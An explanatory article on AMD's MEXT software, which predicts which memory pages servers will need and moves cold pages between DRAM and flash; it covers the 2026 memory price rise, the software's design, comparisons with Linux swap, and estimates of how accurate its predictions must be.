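# AMD's use of MEXT software to run servers with half the DRAM

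## What AMD announced and why server memory matters

MEXT is software that lets a server run with less DRAM, its fast working memory, than its programs would normally need. It moves rarely used data onto cheaper flash drives and tries to bring each piece back before a program uses it. In June 2026, AMD, the American company that designs EPYC server processors, bought the start-up that wrote MEXT. Roach (2026), in *AMD is running over 100 servers at 50% DRAM capacity with MEXT*, reported on 11 November that more than 100 servers in AMD's IT infrastructure were running at 50% DRAM capacity, with 95% of the performance of a full-DRAM system "in certain applications". AMD plans to have 2,000 such servers in 2027.

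AMD made the announcement at a press event in Las Vegas on Wednesday 4 November, where it was also launching its EPYC Venice processors, according to Müller (2026), *AMD quer frear a crise de memória RAM com tecnologia revolucionária*. TECH+'s *実効メモリ容量を最大3倍へ、AMD MEXTがAI予測とSSDでDRAMコストを削減* (2026) calls the event "AMD in Depth 2026". Gary Smerdon, who co-founded MEXT and is now a corporate vice president at AMD, has since argued for the software in the trade press. Martin (2026), in *AMD Wants To Help Partners Cut High Memory Costs With Paid Software*, reports AMD's count of 145 servers in the initial deployment and quotes Smerdon's simplest version of the offer: a customer who would have bought 2 terabytes (TB) of DRAM for a server could buy 1 TB.

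### What a server keeps in memory

Programs on that 2 TB server work on data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), because the processor cannot compute directly on the contents of a drive. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second unless the chip keeps renewing it, so the memory loses everything when the power goes off. But the processor waits only about 100 nanoseconds for data from DRAM. Flash, the storage inside solid-state drives, holds its charge for years without power and costs far less per terabyte, but a read typically takes tens of microseconds or more, hundreds of times as long. The drives that MEXT uses connect to the server through NVMe, an interface designed for fast flash storage.

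An operating system such as Linux divides memory into pages, which are fixed-size blocks that usually hold 4 kilobytes each. A server with 2 TB of memory has about 537 million of them. The system keeps a table for each program that matches the addresses the program uses with places in DRAM. The table can also mark a page as absent from DRAM, and running a server with less DRAM depends on this ability.

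Many of the 537 million pages are rarely used. A program may load its settings at startup and never read them again, or keep the results of a step it finished an hour ago. A page that no program has used for some time is called a cold page. According to TECH+, AMD bases its argument on the premise that programs seldom access most of the data in DRAM.

If 1 TB of flash replaces half of the server's 2 TB of DRAM, programs still have 2 TB of usable memory. When they fill it, about 268 million pages must be on the drive at any moment, and the server's speed depends on which pages those are. If the programs keep only 700 GB of pages in regular use, all of those fit in DRAM, only cold pages go to flash, and users notice little difference. But if one program repeatedly goes through the full 2 TB, at least half of the pages it needs on each pass must come from the drive, no matter which pages the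 software keeps in DRAM.

A page miss occurs when a program tries to use a page that is not in DRAM. The processor stops the program and hands control to the operating system, which finds space in DRAM, often by moving another page to the drive. The program cannot continue until the operating system has read in the missing page and corrected the page table.

Operating systems have handled memory shortages this way for decades, using a technique called swap. EconoTimes' *AMD Estimates 82% Cost Savings on Mext Memory Expansion* (2026) explains that conventional swap can move data after memory is already under pressure, which leaves programs waiting for the data they need. MEXT adds prefetching, which predicts which pages programs will need and fetches them in advance. If the prediction is correct, the program can read the page from DRAM without that wait. SiliconANGLE's *AMD buys data center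 memory optimization startup Mext* (2026) classes the product as memory tiering, the general term for keeping frequently used pages in fast memory and rarely used ones in slower, cheaper memory.

The software can also expand a server's apparent memory without removing any DRAM. Smerdon told Martin that it can make 1 TB of DRAM look like 1.2 TB, 2 TB or even 4 TB. This matters for reading AMD's claim because good results for one use do not automatically carry over to the other. A customer who replaces DRAM with flash wants to know how much slower the server is than one with the full 2 TB. For a customer who adds flash to existing DRAM, the fair comparison is with the old 1 TB server, which may not have been able to run the larger job at all.

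### Why DRAM became scarce

As late as May 2025, buyers still largely set the price of memory. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, opened talks that month with the three main DRAM makers about supplies for 2026, according to *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, by the market researcher TrendForce. That changed in the third quarter, when companies installed AI servers faster than expected. The large cloud providers began stockpiling DDR5, the current standard type of server DRAM, and planning their purchases for 2026 and 2027. A widespread shortage followed. In *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, published on 29 October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%.

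The price increases forecast for early 2026 were much steeper. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* attributed the first quarter's rise to American cloud companies, which had locked in production capacity and left other buyers to accept higher prices. It expected server DRAM prices to rise by more than 60% that quarter. In the spring, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) described memory makers moving capacity towards servers and HBM, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors. Price increases then slowed. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), from 3 July, found that PC and smartphone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), from 9 July,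 reported that several American cloud companies had signed multi-year contracts that restrict further increases for them.

Flash prices rose as well. NAND is the type of flash in solid-state drives, and the three forecasts for 2026 set it beside conventional DRAM, with each figure giving the expected rise in contract prices over the quarter before:

| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
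|---|---|---|
| First | 55–60% | 33–38% |
| Second | 58–63% | 70–75% |
| Third | 13–18% | 10–15% |

Compounding the forecast midpoints puts the DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 at about 2.9 times its late-2025 level, and the flash price at about 2.6 times. Actual contract prices may have differed. TrendForce noted that server DDR5 contract prices rose well above market expectations in the last quarter of 2025. When MEXT launched its product in the spring of 2026, it cited a 3.5-fold surge in two quarters, but the forecasts for the two quarters before the launch compound to a little under twofold. MEXT did not name the price series it used, and it has an incentive to choose the steepest one because its product lets customers buy less memory.

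Because DRAM and flash prices rose by similar factors, flash is still roughly as cheap relative to DRAM as it was before the shortage, but replacing DRAM with flash now saves more money. MEXT says flash costs one fiftieth as much as DRAM. At that ratio, if a terabyte of DRAM cost 50 units at the end of 2025, a terabyte of flash cost 1 unit, and replacing the DRAM with flash saved 49 units. After the forecast price increases, the same replacement would save about 142 units.

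In *Forecast*, a summary published on 26 March, the research firm Gartner expects DRAM prices to rise 125% for 2026 as a whole, with supply 6.3% short of demand and revenue up 151% (Pant, 2026). Those growth rates imply that makers will sell only about 12% more memory than in 2025. Servers account for 38% of the bits and 45% of the revenue, so server buyers pay roughly a third more per bit than everyone else, perhaps in part because the total includes costly memory for AI systems. Gartner also expects the shortage to eliminate 7% of the demand from smartphones and PCs, measured in gigabytes.

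### AMD's interest in the problem

AMD's EPYC processors need DRAM, which AMD does not make. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027, but *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that tight memory supplies could hold back the growth of the server market. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, said that some memory suppliers expect shortages to last through 2030. He also expects AMD's revenue from PC chips to fall over the next year. *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory for servers’* (Roach, 2026) reports that he sees a benefit in this, because memory that PC makers do not buy can go into servers.

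Software that gets more use out of each terabyte would ease the same constraint. It would also tie customers to AMD's hardware, because MEXT runs only on EPYC processors, though Smerdon hinted to Martin that it could eventually extend to other AMD processors. AMD plans to charge for a licence but has not said how much, or when the software will go on general sale.

### From start-up to AMD product

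Smerdon and others founded MEXT in 2023 because they believed the cost of DRAM would come to limit computing. Smerdon had earlier spent 15 years at AMD and then held leadership posts at several companies, including Fusion-io, which built flash storage for servers. MEXT's product, Predictive Memory, went on sale in April 2026. In the launch announcement, AMD vice president Robert Hormuth said that AMD had been working closely with the start-up and saw its technology as a strong answer to the problem of scaling memory. A senior vice president at the research firm IDC said in the same announcement that the timing was favourable, but that companies should test the software's performance themselves before relying on it.

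The launch announcement promised to cut infrastructure costs by 50% and expand usable memory two to four times. Smerdon also said in the announcement that DRAM already accounted for half the cost of a server. If so, removing half the DRAM would cut the server's price by at most a quarter, before adding the cost of flash drives and the licence. A customer could still reach 50% by using the extra usable memory to fit the work of two servers into one, but only where memory, not the processor, limits how much work a server can do.

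AMD bought MEXT on 15 June 2026, about two months after the launch. In its announcement, AMD (2026) called memory "a critical constraint across cloud and enterprise environments" and said it would integrate the technology across its data-centre products. The companies did not disclose the terms, which SiliconANGLE took as a sign that the price was probably small. SiliconANGLE also quoted an analyst at the investment bank Benchmark, who called the deal a "technology tuck-in" that was unlikely to add much to AMD's revenue in the near term.

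### Three questions inside one claim

The November announcement mixes several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Calculation can partly show whether the method can work at all. The number of misses that prediction must prevent for a program to keep 95% of its speed depends on how much slower flash is than DRAM and how often the program needs a page that is not in DRAM.

Martin traces the 95% figure to a test in which AMD ran electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and check chips, with half the system's original DRAM. A memory-intensive AI agent kept 90% of its performance with the same reduction. Results like these depend heavily on how many of a program's pages are cold, so a figure from chip design can't be assumed to hold for a database or a web service.

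It is unclear whether AMD's own servers are running with less DRAM. Roach's summary puts the servers, the 50% and the 95% in one sentence, which could be read to mean that AMD removed half the memory from more than 100 working machines and measured a loss of 5%. EconoTimes reports that the same deployment added about 58 TB of usable memory across 86 to 145 machines. Both descriptions could be true if AMD fitted the servers with half the DRAM they would otherwise have needed and counts the flash as the added memory. But if AMD kept the existing DRAM and added flash, the servers' running well would not show that a server can manage with half the DRAM.

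## How MEXT moves pages between DRAM and flash

MEXT has to predict which pages on the drive a program will need next, whether AMD took DRAM out of its servers or added flash to them. According to LaPedus's *AMD Acquires ‘Predictive Memory’ Startup*, the start-up compared this task to a large language model predicting the next word in a sentence.

### From DRAM to the drive and back

Suppose an engineer is checking a chip design on a server with 1 TB of DRAM and 1 TB of flash. When the program finishes one section of the circuit and moves on to the next, a page that holds data on the first section's wiring sits unused in DRAM.

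Software can find cold pages using a bit in the page table that the processor sets whenever a program uses the page. If the software clears the bit and finds it still clear a minute later, no program has used the page in that time. Designers choose how long a page must go unused before it counts as cold. A presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference defined a cold page as one that no program had used in the last N milliseconds, and let N vary over time. If N is too small, the software moves pages out of DRAM shortly before programs need them again. If N is too large, idle pages keep taking up DRAM. AMD has not published MEXT's rule for classifying pages as cold.

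Once MEXT classes the wiring page as cold, its driver copies the page to the drive. The page table must then show the page as absent, and its 4 kilobytes of DRAM become free for other data. The program does not wait for the copy, because it writes only to DRAM and the driver copies the data to flash afterwards. In a September talk, *Radical Reduction in Computing Costs With AI-Powered Predictive Memory*, Smerdon (2025) headed this part "Writing to Memory Is Easy". Writing is harder when the page is already on the drive, because a program usually changes only a few bytes and the rest of the page has to be in DRAM first. A write can therefore cause a page miss, just as a read can.

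The wiring page may stay on the drive for minutes or hours. The AI engine uses the recent pattern of memory use to predict which pages on the drive a program will need next. If the checking program always returns to the first section after it finishes the third, the engine can learn that pattern. When the engine predicts that the program will need the wiring page, the software makes room in DRAM and reads the page back from flash. The program then reads it from DRAM at normal speed. Smerdon told Martin that, to the program and the operating system, the pages "were there the whole time".

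The engine has to predict the need for a page early enough to fetch it from flash, which takes 50 microseconds according to Smerdon's slides. A page requested 60 microseconds before the program needs it arrives in time, but if the engine requests it only 20 microseconds ahead, the program waits for 30 microseconds. A processor core running at 4 gigahertz goes through 200,000 clock cycles in 50 microseconds, so to avoid a wait, the engine has to predict what a busy program will do at least that many cycles ahead.

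### When a prediction fails

If the engine does not predict the program's return to the first section, the program hits a page miss and stops while the software fetches the wiring page from flash. Smerdon (2025) wrote in *AI-Powered Predictive Memory*, a set of conference slides from August, that the miss also prompts the AI engine to push related pages into DRAM. In this example, those would be the other pages describing the same section of the circuit. Smerdon gave the goal as "all but initial miss happen as quickly as possible", which seems to mean that the program may have to wait for the first page but should not have to wait for later ones.

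Prefetching a section's pages could save a lot of waiting. If the section fills 1,000 pages and the program waits 50 microseconds for each one, it waits 50 milliseconds in total. If the first miss brings in the other 999 pages before the program reaches them, it waits only 50 microseconds. NVMe drives can handle many reads at once, so fetching the pages as a group is much faster than fetching them one by one. But the benefit depends on the engine identifying which pages belong together, and on the program spending long enough on the first few for the others to arrive.

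The engine can also make the opposite mistake and fetch a page that no program uses. Reading that page keeps the drive busy, and storing it takes up space in DRAM. When DRAM is full, the fetched page displaces another, and if a program soon needs the displaced page, the bad prediction has caused a miss. The engine therefore can't avoid misses by fetching every page that a program might use.

### The driver, the AI engine and RAM View

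MEXT has three parts. One is a driver, a small addition to Linux that moves the pages. xpu.pub's *Slash Server Costs Without Hardware or Software Changes* (2025), a post that MEXT sponsored, describes a design that needs at most a driver and ordinary background software, and no changes to applications or the kernel, the core of the operating system.

AMD has not explained how the driver handles page misses without changes to the kernel, but Linux offers at least two ways to do it. The userfaultfd feature can pass a miss to an ordinary program, which then supplies the page. A driver can also present its storage to Linux as a swap device, so that existing kernel code handles much of the work.

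The AI engine decides which pages to bring back. Smerdon called it an "ensemble" of models when speaking to Martin, meaning that it combines several. Smerdon's September 2025 slides show three families in the engine's development:

- Heuristics are fixed rules that need no training. A simple one would be to fetch the next page in line after a program has used three in a row. MEXT's versions have the names Savant and Leopard.
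- LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary of earlier items forward. MEXT developed one called L1 and another, L1A, with attention, a technique that lets a model give more weight to the earlier items that matter most.
- Transformers rely on attention throughout and are the type of network behind today's large language models. MEXT's are Transcend and a hybrid called T2.

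LSTMs suit the task because a program's use of memory forms a sequence. Harvard Edge's *Week 9* (2024), a set of course notes, describes the task as predicting which addresses a program will use next from those it has already used, and warns that this is harder than it might seem. One difficulty is the number of possible answers. A language model chooses each word or part of a word from perhaps 100,000 options, while a server with 2 TB of usable memory has about 537 million pages. Designers can reduce the number of possible answers by predicting the distance between one page the program uses and the next one it uses. A program that uses every eighth page produces the same distance each time, however many pages it covers.

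TECH+ reports that RAM View, the monitoring tool, makes cold data visible, which would let a customer check how much of a server's DRAM is idle before deciding how much to replace. The tool appears to have been called MEXT View in 2025, and according to Smerdon's slides it also showed how accurate the engine's predictions were. Martin reports that the server maker HPE plans to sell machines with RAM View already installed.

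### Why the models train on the customer's server

Smerdon told Martin that it is not practical to train the models in advance, so they train continuously in the background on each customer's own memory use. Linux usually places a program's data at different addresses each time the program starts, so the same address may hold unrelated data in the next run. The order in which a program uses its pages also depends on the data it is working on. A language model can learn from billions of documents because most words mean much the same in all of them, but memory addresses lack that consistency. Some general habits, such as going through pages in order, do carry over from one program to another.

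Smerdon says that training takes less than a second, and that the models then make "very good predictions" and improve a little over time. Training needs no GPU, the type of processor that usually trains AI models. *MEXT*, a 2026 profile by the analyst firm NAND Research, reports MEXT's claims that training and prediction both run on a single processor core and that a prediction takes microseconds.

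A rough calculation suggests that these speeds are possible if the models are very small. A server core can perform at most about 250 billion arithmetic operations per second. Training a neural network takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each example. In one second, a core could therefore train a model with about 400,000 parameters on 100,000 examples of past page use. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, or around 3 microseconds for a model of that size. MEXT compares the task to next-word prediction, which is similar in form, but its models must be something like a million times smaller than large language models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

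Fast training matters most when a program changes what it is doing. When the chip-checking program moves from checking the wiring to simulating signals, the patterns the models learned earlier may no longer apply, and misses are likely to increase until the models learn the new ones. The seconds lost matter little in a job that runs for hours and has only a few such stages. A server that runs many short jobs would spend more of its time in this learning period.

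NAND Research warns that predictions may be less accurate and delays more variable for workloads with more random memory use. A plausible example is a database that looks up customers' records when they log in. If each login is independent of the last, even a perfect model of past logins could not predict whose record comes next, though it could still learn which customers log in most often.

### How ordinary swap handles the same page

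Swap can also move the wiring page to a drive and bring it back. The main difference is what starts the return journey:

| Stage | Ordinary swap | MEXT, by AMD's account |
|---|---|---|
| The page goes cold | It usually stays in DRAM until memory runs short | The software looks for cold pages and moves them to flash |
| The page is on the drive | Linux waits for a program to ask for it | The AI engine keeps predicting which pages programs will need |
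| The program is about to need it | Nothing happens | The software reads the page into DRAM |
| The program uses it | The program stops until the page arrives | The program continues if the prediction was right and early enough |
| The page is still on the drive | This is the normal case | The software fetches the page, and the engine pushes related ones |

Linux does some prefetching of its own. After a miss, it can read neighbouring pages along with the requested one, up to eight in all by default. This helps a program that goes through its data in order, but the prefetching starts only after the program has stopped to wait for the missing page, and a program may not use neighbouring pages together.

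Other systems also move cold pages out early. Yelam, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *PageFlex* that Google and Meta already move cold data to compressed memory and NVMe drives without changing applications, and that these systems rely on Linux's standard paging policies. If MEXT outperforms them, the improvement has to come mostly from bringing pages back at the right time.

Even a correct prediction can leave some delay. *HoPP* (2023), a study of prefetching for swap, points out that a program may still trigger a page fault, the interruption behind a page miss, when it uses a page that is already in DRAM. This happens when the prefetcher has not yet updated the program's page table to point to the page. The operating system then has to make that update, which takes far less time than a read from flash but adds up over millions of pages. MEXT would avoid this delay if its driver updates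 the table as each page arrives. Smerdon's description to Martin suggests that it does, but AMD has not published the details.

Swap on an equally fast drive is therefore a useful comparison for customers. NAND Research notes that recent versions of Linux include, at no additional cost, tiering features and zswap, which compresses pages and keeps them in DRAM instead of sending them straight to a drive. If a server has enough cold pages, these tools might also let it run with much less DRAM. Comparing MEXT with a server that has full DRAM measures the loss of speed, but not how much of the result comes from the AI engine.

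### What a server needs to run MEXT

AMD's product page for MEXT, *Making Flash Work Like DRAM*, says that installation requires a dedicated NVMe drive and that the administrator must turn swap off. According to TECH+, an ordinary drive will do. Reserving it for MEXT makes sense because other software using the same drive could delay an urgently needed page. A server with 1 TB of DRAM needs at least 2 TB of flash to reach the threefold memory expansion that TECH+ reports as AMD's maximum.

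AMD does not explain why swap must be off. One possible reason is that Linux and MEXT would otherwise move pages independently, and Linux might send a page to its swap drive just after MEXT had brought it back to DRAM. The requirement would also make sense if MEXT's driver registered its own drive as the only swap device, so it does not show how MEXT works inside Linux.

MEXT runs on the common versions of Linux, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE. AMD says installation takes one command and a few minutes. Smerdon told Martin that the software can run directly on a server, inside virtual machines or in containers, on a company's own premises or in the cloud.

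AMD recommends MEXT for programs that are short of memory and need more than 64 GB of DRAM. The 64 GB figure is a guide to which customers benefit most, and AMD does not present it as a strict minimum. AMD probably recommends MEXT for larger servers because much of the software's overhead is the same on any server, while the DRAM saved by halving memory grows from 32 GB on a 64 GB server to 1 TB on a 2 TB server.

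On its product page, AMD asks for two processor cores to cover that overhead, one for the AI engine and one for the daemon, a program that runs permanently in the background. Smerdon told Martin that training uses one core, which is consistent with AMD's figure if Smerdon was counting only the AI engine's core. NAND Research also gives a figure of one core, which covers only training and prediction. A customer should plan for two. Two cores are about 6% of a 32-core processor but less than 1% of a 256-core one. A program that could otherwise keep every core busy would lose roughly that share of its speed, even if every prediction were correct. Martin writes that MEXT "needs lots of CPU cores", and HPE's first "Mext-ready" servers will have EPYC processors with high core counts.

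MEXT's slides from August 2025 listed Intel, AMD and ARM processors as supported, and Smerdon repeated the list in September. By November 2026, after AMD had bought MEXT, the software supported only AMD's EPYC processors. Nothing in AMD's public description requires EPYC, since Intel and ARM servers also have page tables and NVMe drives. The restriction therefore looks more commercial than technical, although AMD may have since added features that depend on its own hardware.

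LeMagIT's *Processeurs : la technologie MEXT d’AMD coupe en deux les besoins de RAM* (2026) reports that MEXT will not work for AI applications, but AMD lists "Agentic AI" as a suitable workload. The two statements may concern different parts of an AI system. Large models usually run on GPUs that have their own memory, and replacing a server's DRAM with flash does not extend that memory. An AI agent also uses ordinary programs, such as web browsers and databases, which keep their memory pages in the server's DRAM.

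### What AMD has not published

The general method is public. *Predictive paging to accelerate memory access* (Ray and colleagues, 2020), a patent granted in December 2020, describes a computer with two kinds of memory and a prediction engine that learns from the past use of pages in the second kind. The application of the same title covers training a neural network on the period just before each prediction and copying pages to the first memory according to how likely a program is to use them. *Multi-Instance Recurrent Neural Network Prediction* (Blagodurov and colleagues, 2020), a patent application, describes a two-memory system that uses several LSTMs. Before AMD bought MEXT, Vishnu, Gurumurthi, Gavrilovska and colleagues, from AMD and the Georgia Institute of Technology, also designed Kleio, a page scheduler that adds machine learning to simpler rules based on past use.

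None of these documents describes MEXT's own engine, and no patent or technical paper from MEXT appears to be public. In January 2025, Sagetap's *Founder Story* called the software "patented", but LaPedus and NAND Research described the engine as "patent-pending" in 2026. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, though an applicant who files only in the United States can ask to keep it private until the patent is granted. The research firm IDC sells a profile of MEXT that evaluates its architecture.

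Smerdon's 2025 slides name the types of model that MEXT had developed, but AMD has not said which of them are in the current product, how large they are, what inputs they use or how the engine combines their predictions. A page miss shows which page a program needed and when, but a model that learned only from misses would have no record of the many pages that programs use without a miss. The marker bits in the page table cover all pages, but they show only whether a program has used a page since the last check. They do not record the order of use, which a model needs to predict a sequence. Checking hundreds of millions of bits more often would also use more processor time.

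AMD has published no figures for prediction accuracy, even though MEXT's monitoring tool was already displaying it in 2025. Customers would need to know both what share of the pages that programs needed from flash arrived in time and what share of the pages that the engine fetched were used. An engine that fetches very few pages can score well on the second measure while programs still wait for most of the pages they need from flash.

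AMD has also not stated whether MEXT encrypts the pages it writes to the drive. Smerdon's August 2025 slides describe the product as "NOT persistent memory", so programs cannot rely on finding their data after a restart. But traces of the pages could remain on the drive, even without power, until something erases or overwrites them. Those pages may contain passwords, customer records or encryption keys. EPYC processors can encrypt what they store in DRAM, but they decrypt it when software reads it, so this alone would not protect a copy on a drive. Customers can use drives that encrypt everything they store, which helps if someone steals or discards the drive. They would still need to ask AMD whether MEXT itself encrypts pages and what happens to old copies when a program ends.

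## How often predictions must succeed

Even without accuracy figures from AMD, the accuracy MEXT's predictions need can be estimated from the difference in speed between DRAM and flash. MEXT's conference slides put a DRAM read at 100 nanoseconds and a flash read at 50 microseconds, which is 500 times as long.

### Checking the ratio

The flash figure is a little optimistic for a current drive. The memory maker Micron lists a typical read time of 75 microseconds for its 7600 server drive. A product guide from the server maker Lenovo, *ThinkSystem 7600 PRO Read Intensive NVMe PCIe 5.0 x4 SSDs*, gives 55 microseconds for the same drive, perhaps because the two companies measured it under different conditions.

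DRAM also slows down on a busy server. The hardware site Chips and Cheese measured memory reads on an AMD EPYC 9575F processor that took 31 to 39 nanoseconds longer under heavy load. If a read takes 100 nanoseconds on an idle server, it takes about 135 on a busy one. Together, these figures give ratios from about 400 to 750, so 500 is a reasonable working figure.

### From the ratio to a limit on page misses

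Suppose a job takes one hour on a server with full DRAM. The processor finds much of the data it needs in small caches on the chip, and goes to DRAM only for the rest. Let f be the share of the hour that the program spends on DRAM accesses, and let m be the share of those accesses that cause a page miss and must wait for flash. Each miss takes 500 times as long as a DRAM access, which adds 499 times the normal delay. The job therefore takes 1 + f × m × 499 hours, and its speed compared with the full-DRAM server is:

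relative performance = 1 / (1 + f × m × 499)

The hardest case is f = 1, a program that does nothing but wait for memory. A program that spends most of its time computing might have an f of 0.3. The table gives the largest share of accesses that can wait for flash in each case:

| Performance kept | f = 1 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 2,850 |
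| 90% | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 1,350 |

These limits look severe partly because programs use DRAM so often. A program can make 10 million accesses per second if each takes 100 nanoseconds. To keep 95% of its speed, it can spend 50 milliseconds of each second waiting for flash, enough for 1,000 page misses. That number is about the same for f = 0.3, because the program makes fewer DRAM accesses but a larger share of them can miss. A server runs many threads (separate streams of instructions) at once, and each can have about 1,000 misses per second.

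### How much prediction has to achieve

Suppose a program spends all its time on DRAM accesses (f = 1) and would need a page from flash once every 1,000 accesses. Without prediction, it runs at 67% of full-DRAM speed. To reach 95%, it can wait for flash only once every 9,500 accesses, so prediction must prevent about 89% of the waits. If the program spends only 30% of its time on DRAM accesses, preventing 65% is enough. For the original program with a drive that takes 75 microseconds per read, prediction must prevent 93%.

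The requirement depends even more on how often the program needs flash. If one access in 100 needs it, prediction must prevent 99% of the waits for the program to keep 95% of its speed. At one access in 10,000, the program keeps 95% of its speed without any prediction. A result like the 95% that Roach reported could therefore come from an excellent AI engine or from a program that rarely needs the pages on the drive.

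Researchers have measured prediction rates not far below 89% in a related setting. *Prefetching in Deep Memory Hierarchies with NVRAM as Main Memory* (2025) reports tests of prefetchers in a computer whose main memory keeps its contents without power. One design prevented more than 73% of misses in a memory cache on memtier, a benchmark for programs that store data in memory for quick lookup. Preventing 73% of the waits in the example above would give 88% of full-DRAM speed. That prefetcher worked with a different kind of memory, though, so its score is only a rough guide to what MEXT can do with pages on flash.

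### Why cold pages make the target reachable

The server with 2 TB of usable memory keeps half of its 537 million pages on flash. If it runs 64 busy threads and its programs use each page on the drive once a day on average, there are about 3,100 page misses per second, or 49 per thread, which slow the server by about a quarter of one percent. If the programs use each of those pages once an hour instead, each thread has about 1,165 misses per second, and performance falls to just under 95% of full speed. In either case, prediction can improve performance only slightly.

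A data warehouse, which stores business records for analysis, may come close to these conditions. xpu.pub cites a finding that only 20% of one data warehouse's memory was hot within two minutes. But a page that sits idle for two minutes may be in use again after five, so the number of misses depends on how often programs return to their cold pages.

Programs that choose pages at random have no such advantage. *Mole* (2026), a paper on memory tiering, uses a test in which a program keeps updating random locations in its data. If half the pages are on flash, half the accesses must wait, and the formula gives 0.4% of full-DRAM speed. To keep 95% of full-DRAM speed, a program that used all 537 million pages equally often could leave only about 57,000 of them on flash, roughly 230 MB out of 2 TB.

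Prediction cannot close that gap, because the program's past accesses don't show which page it will need next. In *Deep-Learning-Driven Prefetching for Far Memory*, Huang, Guo and Zhang (2025) describe a system that keeps pages in another server's memory and uses a small neural network to fetch them early. For completely random accesses, their system falls back on simple rules or does no prefetching. They expect machine learning to help with programs that repeat the same steps, such as following the links in a graph, even when the order of pages looks irregular.

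Their paper also shows that flash's delay is much harder to hide than that of other slow memory. Fetching a page over a fast network takes about 2 microseconds, and they estimate that a program would run 13 times slower if half of its memory accesses went over the network. If half went to flash, it would run 250 times slower.

Many real programs fall between these extremes. If a small group of customers accounts for nearly all the lookups in a database, the pages holding their records stay in DRAM, so misses are rare.

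### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats accesses as happening one at a time. A processor core can have several DRAM reads under way at once, but a page miss stops the whole thread. A program with many overlapping reads therefore makes more accesses per second than the formula implies, so a smaller share of them can wait for flash. The allowance of 1,000 misses per second still holds, because it depends only on how long each miss stops the thread.

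Page misses can also overlap. While one thread waits for flash, the core can run another, so it loses little work if another thread is always ready. *Memory Fit* (2026), a paper on matching pages to different kinds of memory, points out that busy pages can suit slower memory better than less busy pages do if the program accesses the busy pages in parallel. The worst case is a chain in which each page contains the address of the next, because the program cannot request a page until it has read the one before.

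The formula also leaves out some of the work of moving a page. According to *xTier* (2026), a study of memory tiering, the operating system must not only copy the page but also isolate it and clear outdated entries from the processor's own copy of the page table. Huang and colleagues measured about 4 microseconds to move a page out of DRAM when a program needed the space. The program in the example, running at 95% speed, brings in about 9,500 pages per second, so it must push out as many. If its own thread did that work, it would lose about 4% of its time, close to the 5% it can lose in total. MEXT can do some of this work in the background, which is one use for the two processor cores that AMD asks customers to set aside.

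Finding out which pages are cold can also slow programs down. Some systems block access to a page for a while and note when a program next tries to use it. *Mole* explains that this delays programs when the page is hot, because they soon try to use it again, but has little effect when the page is cold. AMD has not said whether MEXT uses this method.

Wrong predictions can offset part of the gain from correct ones by displacing pages that the program needs. The program in the example needs 10,000 pages from flash over 10 million accesses, and prediction must prevent about 8,950 of the waits to keep performance at 95%. If only half of the pages that the engine fetches are useful, it also fetches about 8,950 pages that the program does not need, and each displaces another page. If the program soon needs one in ten of those displaced pages, it waits about 900 more times, and its performance drops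 to 91%.

Needless moves can slow a program even when they cause no extra misses. *ARMS* (2025) reports that HeMem, an earlier tiering system, made many wasteful moves while running the XSBench benchmark, and that the copying used up memory bandwidth the program needed.

Timing makes such mistakes more likely. *xTier* found that a page typically stays busy for only a few milliseconds, so software that checks every 100 milliseconds may move a page after the activity has ended. It recommends moving only pages whose future use will justify the work of moving them. *xTier* covers slower memory that programs can use directly, without moving the page first. With flash, a correct guess avoids a 50-microsecond wait, while the work involved takes only a few microseconds, so MEXT can make more wrong guesses than such systems can and still save time.

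### Slow requests behind a good average

A server can keep 95% of its average speed while some of its users wait much longer than usual. For example, if a web service answers each request in 1 millisecond with full DRAM, 100 requests at 95% performance take about 5.3 milliseconds longer in total. If page misses are spread evenly, each request takes about 0.05 milliseconds longer, too little for users to notice. But if one request incurs the whole delay, it takes 6.3 milliseconds, more than six times as long as the others.

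Misses probably come in groups, because prediction fails most often when a program starts doing something new. An engineer running a chip check overnight cares only about when the whole job finishes. For a web service or a trading system, the slowest 1% of requests may matter more than the average, and a prediction success rate such as 95% does not show how slow those requests are.

The drive itself can also be slow. Micron advertises that its 7500 drive, the model before the 7600, completes 99.9999% of 4-kilobyte reads in less than 1 millisecond. Up to one read in a million could therefore take 1 millisecond or more, at least 20 times the 50 microseconds in the formula. If 64 threads each had 1,000 misses per second, such a read could occur about every 16 seconds. According to Micron's notes, the test used only reads, with up to 128 requests waiting at once. MEXT also writes to the drive,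 and writes can delay the reads behind them.

### The drive's bandwidth

Even perfect prediction cannot bring in pages faster than the drive can supply them. A program that repeatedly reads 2 TB of data in order is easy to predict, but with half the DRAM, at least 1 TB must come from the drive on every pass. The 7600 reads at most 12 GB per second, so each pass takes at least 83 seconds. The EPYC processor that Chips and Cheese tested could read from DRAM at about 570 GB per second, so it could read all 2 TB in 3.5 seconds. The program keeps its speed only if each pass includes at least 83 seconds of computing.

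Random reads face a similar limit. Micron lists 2.1 million per second, but measured that rate with 512 requests waiting at once. Each request therefore took about 240 microseconds on average (512 divided by 2.1 million per second), more than three times the listed 75 microseconds. A drive cannot deliver its highest read rate and its shortest delay at the same time, so MEXT needs to make its predictions earlier when the drive is busy.

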